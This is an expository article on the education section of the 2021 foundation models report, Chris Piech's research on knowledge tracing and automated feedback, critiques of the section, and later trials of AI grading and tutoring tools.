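# Chris Piech and the Education Section of the 2021 Foundation Models Report

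## What the education section argued, and who wrote it

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, surveys the large, general-purpose AI models that had begun to replace software made for single tasks. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published it in August 2021. Its 26 sections cover what the models can do, how they work, where people might use them and what harm might follow. Three of the sections deal with the fields of healthcare, law and education. The education section, 3.3, is about six pages long. Its eleven authors argue that a general model, adapted to many tasks, could help students and teachers in ways that earlier educational software could not.

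### The report and its authors

The report defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was a leading example in 2021. Developers train such models mostly by self-supervision, in which they hide part of the data, such as one word of a sentence, and the model learns to predict it. Nobody has to label examples by hand, so the training data can be very large. People can then adapt the model to a particular task by training it further on a smaller dataset or by including instructions and examples in its input.

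Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because a foundation model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for others. The name drew criticism at once. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) objected that it was a new term for an existing general approach. Tech Brew (2021) quoted a critic who called it a rebrand that separated large language models from earlier criticism of them. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves written that the underlying techniques were decades old. They thought the scale was new, along with the range of uses that came with it.

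Percy Liang, the center's director, conceived the report and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani. More than a hundred people took part, and each section has its own list of authors. The education section lists Ali Malik first and Chris Piech last. The other nine, in alphabetical order, are Emma Brunskill, Dorottya Demszky, Moussa Doumbouya, Noah Goodman, Drew A. Hudson, Pang Wei Koh, Allen Nie, Hamed Nilforoshan and Alex Tamkin. The report does not identify who wrote which passages of the section, and it warns that not every author holds every view it contains. The section's claims are therefore joint, and evidence of Piech's personal views has to come from elsewhere. Piech's publication list includes other papers with six of his ten co-authors on the section.

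### Piech's work before the report

Piech grew up in Nairobi and Kuala Lumpur, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and stayed there to teach. He applies machine learning to human learning, and in much of his research before 2021 he encountered the problem that the education section later addressed.

One line of this work was knowledge tracing, the task of estimating what a student knows from past answers. Each interaction is a pair xₜ = (qₜ, aₜ), where qₜ identifies the exercise and aₜ records whether the student got it right. The model predicts aₜ₊₁ from the interactions so far and the next exercise, qₜ₊₁. The standard method of the time kept one yes-or-no variable for each concept, and experts had to decide which concept each exercise tested. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), by Piech, Bassen and colleagues, used a recurrent neural network instead. After each answer, the network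 updates a list of numbers, the hidden state hₜ, by the rule hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b), where W, U and b are values it learns from data. It then uses hₜ to compute the probability that the student would answer each exercise correctly.

They tested it on 1.4 million exercises that 47,495 students had completed on Khan Academy, a free learning site. They measured the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing. The network scored 0.85, against 0.68 for the standard method. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, later found that a simpler design could predict better on several datasets. The hidden state is also hard to interpret, as noted in *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation*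 (2025), so a teacher cannot easily use it to tell what a student lacks. A more basic limit is that the model receives only "right" or "wrong", not the answer itself, so it has very little information for explaining a mistake.

Piech's work on automated feedback analyzed students' answers themselves. In *Learning Program Embeddings to Propagate Feedback on Student Code* (2015), Piech, Huang and colleagues aimed to extend a teacher's comments on a few student programs to many similar ones. They ran each program, and each of its parts, and recorded the state before and after. A neural network turned those states into vectors, f(before) and f(after), and gave each program A a matrix M_A such that f(after) = M_A · f(before). Programs that behave alike then have similar matrices. A further network combined the matrices of a program's parts to represent its structure as well as its result.

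Given comments on 500 programs, the method could extend feedback to between 12 and 214 times as many, depending on the assignment, and 90% of the comments it applied were correct. A script wrote the original comments in place of human graders, so the test measured how well the method copied feedback, not how good the feedback was. On the hardest assignment, the method recovered 44% of the comments on what a program did but only 8% of those on style. It also needed a lot of data. The 214-fold result came from an assignment with more than 11 million students, and the researchers conceded that much work remained for courses without tens of thousands of submissions per problem. They suggested that a future system might learn from code written outside the classroom, an idea that was central to the education section six years later.

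By April 2021 Piech's team had moved in that direction. Stanford HAI's *AI in Education* (2021) describes a conference where Piech reported that training a deep learning system on simple student code had not worked for grading. Having teachers train the system helped only slightly, he said, but the team was now making progress by reusing what a system had learned from past exams.

Piech was meanwhile trying to increase the number of human teachers. In spring 2020, when the pandemic closed classrooms, he and his Stanford colleague Mehran Sahami opened the first half of the university's introductory programming course to the public as Code in Place. According to Stanford News' *Famous Stanford coding course seeks to repeat success of novel model* (2021), it reached over 10,000 students in 120 countries with 900 volunteer teachers. Students watch recorded lectures, do programming assignments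 and meet weekly online in a section of about ten with one volunteer, usually a working programmer or an advanced student. In Scientific American's *How We Got More Than 10,000 Students from 120 Countries*, the organizers wrote that they expect the number of people eager to teach to grow in proportion to the number eager to learn, which would let personal teaching expand almost without limit. Burks (2026) reports in *Creators of Code in Place champion human connection in two new courses* that nearly 100,000 students and 10,000 instructors had taken part by September 2026, and Piech put the completion rate at around 70%. The course has also hosted trials of AI tutors.

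Piech had voiced doubts about automation before the report. With Lisa Einstein, a science educator, he wrote *A Vision of AI for Joyful Education* for Scientific American, which is dated 2020 in the report and 2019 on Piech's own list. Researchers had long pursued an autonomous tutor, a program that would follow each student and teach without a human. Piech and Einstein questioned whether that was worth building. They feared that it would weaken students' social and emotional development, give governments and privileged groups more power, and expose children's private data. They proposed six research goals instead. AI should bring about more human teaching, generate inspiring problems, give feedback without needing huge amounts of student data, follow how students work as well as what they hand in, translate materials, and protect children online. A year or so later, foundation models seemed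 to make it possible to give feedback using little student data.

### The argument for a general model

The education section begins with the cost of education. It cites the United Nations goal of inclusive, quality education for all, then notes that the price per student is rising faster than costs in the wider economy, that student debt in the United States stands at $1.6 trillion, and that there is a growing need to retrain adults. On this account, demand exceeds what schools and universities can supply. The figures are good evidence of a shortage, but the section does not estimate how much of it software could relieve, or at what price.

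The education section next argues that earlier software failed to fill the gap. Researchers had built a custom system for each narrow task and collected a large dataset for it from scratch. That is expensive, and for most teaching it is impossible because an ordinary class produces far too few answers to train on. The section adds that even in courses with millions of students, algorithms trained on labeled answers could barely interpret the reasoning behind four-line programs. Piech's experience supports this premise better than any other in the argument.

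The authors' main claim is that one broadly trained model could carry knowledge across tasks and subjects. It would first learn code, mathematics or prose from sources outside the classroom, and would then need only a little classroom data. In two early successes, MathBERT, a language model adapted to mathematical text, had improved knowledge tracing, and a model adapted to public code had helped grade a Stanford programming exam. These results are good evidence that outside data can make up for scarce student data, but weaker evidence that one model can handle many tasks, because each used a separate model fitted to a separate task. In a summary on the center's website, Bommasani and colleagues accordingly described the promise in education as "yet to be realized."

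If the claim holds, the same model could help understand students, assist teachers and create teaching material. The section covers two of these uses in detail, diagnosing misconceptions and giving instruction. It gives much less space to helping teachers, which is odd given Piech's essay.

What the model would have to be capable of is the most specific part of the section. The authors name three abilities:

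- **Subject knowledge.** The model must know the physics or the programming that the student is learning. Here the authors thought the models of 2021 "directly helpful" already. GPT-3, they wrote, could pick up what fluent code looks like from a few examples.
- **Noticing.** In education research this means inferring *why* a student made a mistake. The authors give the case of a student who adds 26 and 19 and answers 315. The student has added 6 and 9 to get 15, added 2 and 1 to get 3, and written the results side by side. A calculator can mark the answer wrong, but a teacher has to see that the student does not know how to carry. The authors considered this ability little explored and difficult, yet achievable, because students' errors follow patterns that recur from class to class.
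- **Pedagogy.** A tutor must also know how to guide: when to ask a question in place of giving the answer, which analogy to use, how hard the next problem should be, how to encourage. The authors did not credit existing models with this. They suggested data from which a model might acquire it, and noted that the right tone for a fifth-grade science class is wrong for a college literature class.

The missing abilities depended on data that was hard to get. Instructors' written feedback on student work would be ideal for noticing, but instructors mostly keep it private. The authors proposed substitutes, such as recordings of lectures and office hours, and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They were more hopeful about models that combine text with speech and images, which might draw the kind of comparisons a language teacher draws.

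### Blodgett and Madaio's objections

In October 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio, both of Microsoft Research, published a reply, *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*. They doubted that the models would deliver the claimed benefits. They also argued that models that worked exactly as described could still do harm, an objection that better technology would not resolve.

They counter the premise about cost with the historical record. Reformers had promised that radio, television and computers would make education cheaper for everyone, but historians found that these efforts led to more impersonal teaching and less regard for teachers. Massive open online courses, which universities began offering worldwide around 2012, are the recent example. Most of the people who used and completed them were already well educated and lived in the Global North, and most courses on the major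 platforms were in English and came from North American institutions. The courses also relied on lecture videos, which teach less effectively than active practice. This is solid evidence about who benefits when education expands by copying a product, but it does not settle what a tool that responds to each student would do. Code in Place, with its small live groups, suggests that a large online course need not be impersonal. But it depends on volunteers to make the teaching personal, so it lends little support to the case for software.

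Blodgett and Madaio object to the general model itself because it would make teaching more uniform. When many applications share one model, its developers' choices about data and tasks affect all of them, and those choices carry particular ideas about what students should learn and how. Blodgett and Madaio cite research on automated essay scoring, which may push students toward the writing style of the dominant culture. In 2021 their concern about general models was an inference from older systems, but it was similar to earlier warnings. In the report's introduction, Bommasani and colleagues had warned that every adapted model inherits the flaws of the model beneath it, and the Scientific American essay had warned that centralized curricula could impose "homogenous learning goals" and leave fewer voices to decide what students learn. The education section mentions biased training data and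 its effect on equal access, but it does not address uniform teaching.

Blodgett and Madaio criticized the proposed training data more concretely. They write that answers on Stack Overflow are often poor teaching, and research on the site had found a culture that drives away beginners and women. Project Gutenberg, an archive of digitized books, is largely in English and could reinforce dominant perspectives and varieties of language. The criticism of Stack Overflow is sound, since the education section proposed the site both for noticing and for a tutor's questions. The section did acknowledge part of the problem. It said that a tutor must speak to students as a trained teacher would, and it cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing hate speech within a day of its release. The criticism of Gutenberg is weaker, because the section suggested it only for subjects such as creative writing.

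Who designs the tools also affects the promise to assist teachers. Communities argue in public about what schools should teach, but only a few organizations have the money and computing power to train a foundation model, so the important decisions would be made before any teacher or student saw the product. The report raised a different concern about teachers, that administrators would use gains in productivity to remove them from the classroom. A school could keep every teacher and still give them no say over the software. The two sides hardly differ on the facts, since Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that foundation models had been built almost exclusively in industry.

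Blodgett and Madaio's last objections concern the three abilities. They point out that the education section uses "understanding" for a student's grasp of a subject, a model's handling of that subject, and a model's handling of pedagogy and student behavior. In their view a model only matches patterns, and a teacher who reads the same word in all three places may trust the model too much. The complaint about wording is fair, but the claim that models only match patterns was disputed within the field. Elsewhere in the report, Bommasani and colleagues tentatively concluded that skepticism about future models' understanding of language might be premature. Schools don't need to settle that dispute, because researchers can test whether a model finds the cause of a student's mistake. It would be harder to settle by testing the related objection that good teachers draw on what they know of a student's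 life and interests. A model could use such knowledge only if someone recorded it, and Blodgett and Madaio expect this to increase surveillance of children. The education section discusses privacy, but mainly as a matter of complying with American law on student records and keeping a model from leaking its training data.

No direct reply from the eleven authors is known. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) responded to the report's critics in general, but it was published on October 18, the day before Blodgett and Madaio's paper. The education section in the July 2022 version of the report does not cite Blodgett and Madaio.

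## Grading student work and finding the cause of a mistake

The education section's main case study is feedback on open-ended work, such as a short paragraph, a physics diagram or a program. The section calls this the feedback challenge. A system must read an answer that may be unlike any in its training data and tell the student what went wrong. Code in Place had made the problem urgent for Piech, who told Stanford University (2021) that the course could scale its instruction and content, "but we couldn't really scale feedback."

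### Subject knowledge and noticing

Bommasani and colleagues split the challenge into subject knowledge and noticing the causes of students' mistakes, because a system such as a calculator can have subject knowledge without being able to notice those causes. A model can learn what good work looks like from public code, textbooks and podcasts, but records of why students fail are scarce. The authors left open whether noticing would come from further training on such records or from a general ability to reason.

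In their example, a student answers 315 to 26 + 19 by writing the column sums, 3 and 15, side by side. The example could be extended with a second student who writes the 5, forgets to carry the 1 and answers 35. Both go wrong at the carry, but they need different help because the first does not see that a column can hold only one digit, while the second knows this but loses the extra ten.

A teacher can check the diagnosis with a new problem. On 47 + 38, where the correct answer is 85, a student who writes the column sums side by side will answer 715, and one who forgets the carry will answer 75. The problem 23 + 14 would not distinguish the two, since both would correctly answer 37. A good diagnosis lets a tutor predict what the student will do next, and the tutor has to choose problems where competing diagnoses lead to different predictions.

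### ProtoTransformer

The section's main evidence was a system that graded programming exams. In *ProtoTransformer* (2021), Wu, Goodman, Piech and a fourth researcher set out to grade a new question after seeing only a few graded answers to it. The system uses the question's rubric, a list of possible mistakes that graders tick off, and decides whether each mistake appears in a given student's program.

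The researchers started with CodeBERT, a model already trained on public code in six programming languages. They trained it further on eight past exams from an introductory university course, with 63 questions and about 24,800 student solutions. Each round of training was set up like the eventual task. The model received ten programs with a particular mistake and ten without it, along with the text of the question and the rubric entry, and had to sort other programs into the same two groups.

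To grade a new question, an instructor marks about ten examples for each label. The model turns each program x into a vector f(x), a list of numbers that places similar programs close together. It then averages the vectors for each label c to get a "prototype":

p_c = (1/K) · Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the K examples with label c.

A new program x* gets the label of the nearest prototype. The probability of label c is

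P(c | x*) = exp(−d(f(x*), p_c)/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d(f(x*), p_k)/τ),

where d is the straight-line distance, the sum runs over all labels k, and τ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the instructor has marked two examples per label. The programs with an off-by-one error lie at (0, 1) and (2, 3), so their prototype is (1, 2). The programs without it lie at (3, 5) and (5, 7), so their prototype is (4, 6). A new program at (4, 2) is 3 units from the first prototype and 4 from the second. The system therefore reports the error, and with τ = 1 the error's probability is e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or about 73%.

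Wu and colleagues tested the system on material they had kept out of its training. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks programs that contain a mistake above those that do not. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier for each rubric entry on the same few examples.

| Material new to the model | ProtoTransformer | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Some rubric items | 84.2% | 66.9% |
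| Whole questions | 88.1% | 64.5% |
| A whole exam | 74.2% | 65.8% |

The figure for teaching assistants was 82.5%. The main result, 88% against 82% for assistants and 65% for standard supervised learning, thus comes from new questions on exams that the model had partly seen. On a wholly new exam, the system scored eight points below the assistants. Wu and colleagues considered this the most faithful test of a system working by itself, and it also matches a course that writes a new exam every term. The education section mentioned only the favorable comparison, crediting the system with "the same effectiveness as human teaching assistants."

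Even the favorable comparison is inexact, because the assistants' figure is the rate at which two or more of them agreed on the same solution, not average precision. The researchers also dropped rubric entries with fewer than 20 examples, although they had pointed out that rare mistakes matter because struggling students tend to make them.

The experiment more firmly supports the claim that outside data can replace scarce classroom data. The system lost more than 10 points on both new rubric items and new exams without CodeBERT's earlier training. Starting from a model trained on ordinary language recovered only about half of that loss, so training on code in particular helped.

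The team then used the system to comment on 16,000 student solutions to a diagnostic exam in a large online programming course. The comments did not affect grades, and without them students would have had to assess their own work. The 1,096 students who answered a survey agreed with the comments 97.9% of the time and rated their usefulness at 4.6 out of 5. The deployment showed that the method could work at a scale no teaching staff could match. The agreement rate is weaker evidence that the comments were accurate, because a student who has misunderstood a concept is poorly placed to judge an explanation of the mistake.

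### Programs that imitate students' mistakes

Piech's group had also developed a method that needs no graded examples. In *Generative Grading* (2019), Malik, Wu and colleagues asked instructors to write a program that imitates a class of students, including their mistakes. Three of the researchers, Malik, Goodman and Piech, later worked on the education section.

They had good reason to avoid grading by hand, because a few answers to any exercise are very common and nearly all the rest are unique. Even after a million solutions, the next one has roughly a 15% chance of being new. Code.org, a nonprofit that provides computer science courses to schools, had recruited thousands of instructors to label 55,000 student programs, but standard methods trained on those labels still performed poorly.

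In one exercise, students write a program that prints a countdown from 10 to 1. The instructor's simulator first picks either a loop or ten separate print statements. If it picks a loop, it then picks whether the loop counts up or down, and then whether the stopping condition is correct or off by one. The instructor sets the probability of each choice, which can depend on earlier choices. Every run produces a program and a record of the choices behind it, so 100,000 runs yield a large labeled dataset.

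A neural network then learns to work backward from a program y to the choices x₁, …, x_T that led to it. It infers them one at a time, each in light of those before:

P(x₁, …, x_T | y) = Π P(x_t | y, x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

This is closer to noticing than ticking a rubric entry, because the result is an account of how the student arrived at the answer.

The method was more accurate than individual human graders on a Code.org exercise with 26 possible misconceptions. On short written answers to a question from the US citizenship exam, it scored 0.93 against 0.97 for humans, on a scale that penalizes both missed and false labels. Malik and colleagues also had teaching assistants grade 30 countdown programs. Assistants who saw the most similar simulated program with its labels already filled in took 507 seconds on average and made 3 errors, while those who graded in the usual way took 1,130 seconds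 and made 8 errors. The trial was small and used a very simple assignment, but it measured accuracy against the professor's own grading.

Sometimes the simulator, given the inferred choices, reproduces a student's program exactly. The match proves that those choices could have produced the program, but the student may have written the same text because of a typing slip. Malik and colleagues call the inference "provably correct" in such cases, which is too strong.

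The main drawback is that someone must write a simulator for every problem. A first-year undergraduate wrote one in a day, but the researchers said the method would likely fail for essay writing, and Wu and colleagues judged it impractical for university exams. The education section suggested combining the two approaches by using simulators to generate training data for a foundation model.

Both methods can find only the mistakes that an instructor has thought to list. Blodgett and Madaio had a broader version of this concern, arguing that teaching must take a form that a model can process and that whatever does not fit may be discarded.

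### Whether newer models can notice

A teacher can now ask a chatbot to diagnose the mistake in a student's answer without providing a rubric or simulator, but it is harder to establish whether the diagnosis is right.

*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 922 real online conversations between mathematics students and human tutors. The tutors had labeled each conversation with the student's likely misconception, chosen from a list of 546. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, each conversation and the full list. Claude ranked the right label first less often than a simple keyword-matching program did.

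Dividing the task into steps worked better. A language model guessed the misconception, a search program found the labels closest in meaning to that guess, and a language model reordered the shortlist. Qwen 2.5, a small open model, gave the best results after the researchers trained it further on labels from tutors, rather than on a substitute such as Stack Overflow. They tested it only on misconceptions absent from its training, so it had not simply memorized the answers. This supports the 2021 prediction that adaptation would help a model notice misconceptions.

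Most of the 546 labels occur only once in the 922 conversations. This counts against the authors' reason for calling noticing "an achievable goal," which was that students' errors follow general patterns. Either the patterns are less common than the authors supposed, or tutors describe the same pattern in many different ways.

One of the conversations suggests that wording is at least part of the problem. A student answered 14 to 7². The tutor labeled the mistake as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system concluded that the student multiplies the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14 for 7². Asking for 7³ would help, since multiplying the base by the exponent gives 21 and doubling gives 14. The tutor never asked, so we can't tell from the conversation which diagnosis is right, but a strict scoring rule counts the system's answer as a miss.

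A percentage for "misconceptions corrected" means little without the scoring rule, which can change the result a great deal. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) measures how often a student can solve a fresh problem after a language model has tutored them on a misconception. The success rate was 42.1% when the final answer had to match the expected text exactly, but 81.3% on the same dialogues when another language model, calibrated against human judgments, did the scoring.

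*Direct Repair Optimization* (2025) trained small language models to repair students' programs and found that the models' feedback also improved, though they had been given no examples of feedback. Some skill at explaining errors evidently comes with skill at the subject. But repairing a program only locates the fault, without revealing what the student was thinking.

Predicting that a student will stay stuck does not explain why the student is struggling, as Wang (2026) points out in *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*. Wang analyzed 2,993 failed submissions from 215 programming students. Given one student who would stay stuck and one who would not, the best model ranked the first as more likely to stay stuck about 68% of the time.

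The word "achievable" has held up well for short exercises whose typical mistakes an instructor can list. The evidence for open conversation is mixed. It is also dated, because models stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since appeared, and their limits can't be inferred from its poor score.

### Feedback tools in real courses

At a public event that the Stanford Graduate School of Education (2025) described in December, Piech said he was "nervous" when the new generation of models arrived in his field. By then his group had helped to build several feedback tools on language models, most of which assist teachers.

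The most widely available tool is a grading assistant for middle school programming projects, which the Piech Lab developed with Code.org. Twenty teachers tried it in a pilot. Klein (2024) reports in *This AI Tool Cut One Teacher's Grading Time in Half* that one of them, Aimee Knaus, used to spend more than two hours grading a class's projects and needed about half as long with the tool. Code.org's chief product officer said that the tool's assessments closely matched those of experienced teachers. Code.org offers it to verified teachers for one unit of its curriculum (*Get started with AI Teaching Assistant*).

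The saving is one teacher's estimate, and the task is narrow. The tool checks whether a project meets clear requirements, such as having at least two changeable elements, which takes subject knowledge but hardly any noticing. It may be most useful to teachers who lack that knowledge. Kevin Barry, a former social studies teacher whose principal had asked him to teach programming, told Klein he used to grade with an answer key he did not understand. Knaus, who already knew the subject, said she would overrule the tool whenever she disagreed with it.

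In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025), Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech studied how to word comments on students' mistakes in a Stanford probability course. They separated "noticing" an error from "responding" to it and set out to automate only the response. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to notice the errors, though a rubric or automated tests could also have done this.

Teaching assistants saw two suggested comments on each student's answer. They could choose one, edit it or write their own. Each decision produced at least one pair, a preferred comment y_w and a rejected comment y_l, for the same input x. After each assignment, the researchers used these pairs to train a small open model, Llama 3.1, by direct preference optimization. The method adjusts the model π to increase

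log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)) ] ),

where π₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. In plain terms, preferred comments become more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original model.

In a blind comparison, ten current or former course staff preferred the trained model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time. During actual grading, however, assistants often wrote their own feedback instead of using either model's. They did so for 49% to 71% of answers in the four rounds without technical faults.

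In an automated evaluation, the preferred comments were warmer than the assistants' but gave students less to work on, which is another reason to doubt preference as a goal. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the trained model's comments 0.99 out of 1 for positive tone and 0.16 for suggesting improvements, while the assistants' comments scored 0.93 and 0.32. The researchers did not measure whether students used the feedback or learned from it.

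The best evidence on how students use feedback comes from a randomized trial in Code in Place, a course with over 8,000 students. In *AI Teaches the Art of Elegant Coding*, Woodrow, Malik and Piech (2024) gave students comments from a language model on their programming style, or how readable and well organized their code was. Students who received comments in real time were five times as likely to look at them as those who received them later. Because the timing was randomly assigned, the speed of the feedback very probably caused the difference.

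Students who viewed the comments were also more likely to make substantial changes to their style, and more than 79% of those changes followed the advice. That comparison is weaker evidence because students chose whether to view the comments, and those who did may have been more inclined to revise anyway. In *CodeStylist* (2026), teaching staff who reviewed a similar tool thought it was promising for finding style violations, but they had limited trust in it and did not consider it a strong aid to learning.

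### From good feedback to learning

Students can like an accurate comment and act on it without learning anything that lasts. *The Future of Feedback* (2026), which Piech co-wrote with Meyer, Köller and others, makes this distinction. It summarizes a workshop of 50 researchers, who agreed that students must use feedback for it to work but that using it is not enough. They found little evidence that students' opinions of feedback predict how much their performance improves. Some studies suggest that those opinions depend more on how credible the source seems than on the quality of the comment. On this view, the 4.6 out of 5 that students gave ProtoTransformer's comments shows little more than that they welcomed them.

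Success on an exercise can also be misleading evidence of learning. Na Nongkhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating adaptive and generative AI-based feedback and recommendations*, compared three versions of a programming practice system with 87 undergraduates in Thailand. Students who received feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4 submitted more correct programs than those who saw only test results, and they widely rated the feedback as helpful. But the researchers had also instructed GPT-4 to provide corrected solutions. One would expect students who can see the answer to submit more correct programs, whether or not they could later write those programs alone.

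Human feedback does not always improve students' later work. *Effects of Human vs. Automatic Feedback on Students' Understanding of AI Concepts* (2020) tracked whether comments on students' code style affected a later group project. Human comments had little effect overall. Mid-range students who received them appeared to do slightly better on style and slightly worse at meeting their project's goals, and the researchers doubted that the benefit justified the labor. The study was about style, and comments on conceptual errors might help more. ProtoTransformer and its successors were measured against teaching assistants, so a system that matched an assistant's comments perfectly would help students only as much as those comments do.

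## AI tutoring and teaching with speech and images

Besides telling students what went wrong, a tutor must decide what to do next, an ability Bommasani and colleagues called pedagogy. A tutor must set suitable problems, encourage students, and ask Socratic questions, which lead students to work out an answer for themselves. The researchers also wanted examples that fit students' interests and language that helps them identify with the subject.

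Teaching depends on noticing the particular mistake a student has made. A tutor could ask a student who answered 315 to 26 + 19 whether two numbers below 50 can add up to more than 100. The same question would not help a student who forgot the carry and answered 35.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested recordings of lectures and office hours, textbooks, and lesson plans as training data. A tutor trained on question-and-answer forums might "parrot common Socratic questions," but that isn't enough, because a question helps only if it fits the student's mistake. Office hours are a more promising source of such questions than lectures, since a lecturer mostly talks without responding to any one student.

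### The first test and how developers make tutors now

In *The AI Teacher Test*, Tack and Piech (2022) tested whether existing models could teach. They took three criteria from the education section: whether a reply sounds like a teacher's, shows an understanding of the student and helps the student. They gave GPT-3 and Blender, a Facebook chatbot, excerpts from real online English lessons and had each write the teacher's next message. People recruited online then compared pairs of messages from the two models and the real teacher.

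From 4,782 comparisons, Tack and Piech estimated a strength α for each reply. Leaving aside the order in which raters saw the replies, the chance that a rater prefers reply i to reply j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αᵢ − αⱼ)).

If a teacher and a model were equally strong, a rater would choose the teacher 50% of the time. On helpfulness, the teachers' strength exceeded Blender's by 0.75 on average and GPT-3's by 0.93, so a rater would choose the teacher over Blender about 68% of the time and over GPT-3 about 72%.

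Raters sometimes preferred a model's reply to the teacher's. In one such case, a student correctly supplied the word "excitement." Blender praised the word and asked for more, while the teacher said "ok good!" and moved on to a sentence about the coronavirus. The raters judged single messages and were not the students, so the test could not show whether anyone learned. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3's only guidance was one sentence describing a polite, helpful and accurate teacher, and newer models soon followed. A year later, the winner of a follow-up competition, described in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (2023), used GPT-3.5.

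Developers now give a model much more detailed instructions, train it further on examples of teaching, or do both. Instructions alone can matter a great deal. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

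The best instructions for a language model may come from recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about how to respond to a student's mistake, a source the education section did not list. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a method that turns the reasoning in such recordings into instructions for the model. They argue that ordinary training on educational data tends to capture surface patterns in the language and miss the reasoning behind it. If so, the data the section proposed had a basic gap, because a lecture video records what a teacher said but seldom why.

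Training models specifically for teaching has not removed the need for supervision. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, a 2026 review of the field, concludes that even these models may not reliably determine what instruction a student needs. It also notes that one of the more encouraging studies used simulated students.

### The GPT Surprise

Nie, Malik, Brunskill and Piech, who all co-wrote the section, were also among the researchers who ran a large trial offering GPT-4 to students in Code in Place in spring 2023. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes 5,831 students who were still active after the first week. The researchers randomly chose 3,581 of them to receive a link to a GPT-4 chat page and an email about it. They wrote instructions to keep the model from simply solving the homework, and they told students about its benefits and drawbacks. The other 2,250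 students received neither the link nor the email. After nine days, everyone could take a four-hour exam that did not count toward the course certificate.

Only 510 students, or 14.2% of those offered the chat, used it before the exam. Yet the offer seems to have discouraged many others from taking the exam. In the group with access, 44.1% took it, against 48.4% of the control group. The difference of 4.3 percentage points remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the higher chance of a false positive when making 15 comparisons. Homework completion fell by a similar amount. The researchers called the result a surprise because other new features in the same course had increased engagement.

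They could not establish the cause. The drop was largest among students aged 23 to 40 and those with some coding experience, which would fit a fear that AI threatened programming jobs. Students may also have left to learn from ChatGPT directly. Only about 2% reported using it outside the class, but the survey came after the course, and students who had left were presumably less likely to answer.

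The effect on exam scores is harder to interpret. The offer effect compares everyone offered the chat with everyone in the control group. It was small, at 0.91 points out of 100 among those who took the exam. The adopter effect is the estimated gain for students who used the chat because it was offered. If the offer makes no difference to the scores of students who ignore it, the whole difference between the groups must come from the adopters, so

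adopter effect = offer effect ÷ share who used the tool.

About 20% of the exam takers in the offered group had used the chat. Dividing the offer effect of 0.91 points by 0.20 gives roughly 4.5, which matches the researchers' estimate of 4.49 points. Their headline estimate of 6.86 points also includes predicted scores for the students who skipped the exam. With those students included, the offer effect was 0.67 points and 14.2% had used the chat. Dividing these gives only 4.7, so the higher figure depends on the researchers' more elaborate statistical method. The 6.86-point estimate has a 90% interval of 0.30 to 14.13 points and is not significant after correction.

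The exam was optional, and the offer of a chatbot changed who took it, so the exam takers in the two groups were not comparable even though the full groups were randomly assigned. Suppose four students would score 60, 80, 90 and 90, an average of 80. If the offer discourages the weakest from taking the exam, the average rises to about 87 even though nobody has learned anything. Predicting the missing scores corrects this bias only if absent students resemble exam takers with similar records.

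The adopter calculation also assumes that the offer affected scores only by getting students to use the chat. Nie and colleagues consider this reasonable, and students who ignored the offer scored about the same as the control group. But the emailed offer also discouraged people from doing homework, which could well have affected their scores. The drop in participation is therefore much better established than the gain in learning.

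Among students from countries with low scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and income, however, the offer raised exam participation by 14.8 points, from 27.5% to 42.3%. This result is based on only 180 students and is not significant after correction. It is also hard to attribute to the chat. The increase amounts to about 16 additional exam takers among the 111 students offered the chat, and 16 students used it, so nearly all of those users would have had to take the exam solely because of the chat.

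### AI that helps human tutors

With Tutor CoPilot, the student still has a conversation with a human tutor. Demszky, who also co-wrote the education section, helped develop it. When a student makes a mistake in an online mathematics session, the tutor can click a button and see three suggested replies, each based on a teaching strategy. The tutor can use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

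The trial ran in spring 2024 with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a southern U.S. school district. Students worked with different tutors from session to session, so Wang and colleagues randomly assigned the tutors. Students passed the short quiz at the end of a lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had access to the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. With the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

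The researchers counted students who did not attempt the quiz as not passing, so missing quizzes could not inflate the main result as missing exams could in Code in Place. Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise, which is a plausible reason for the gain. Some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for young children, a problem of tone that the education section had anticipated.

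The effect on longer-term learning is uncertain. The researchers originally named year-end test scores as their main outcome, but found no significant improvement. The trial was a weak test of that outcome because it lasted only seven weeks and most students had little contact with tutors who had the tool.

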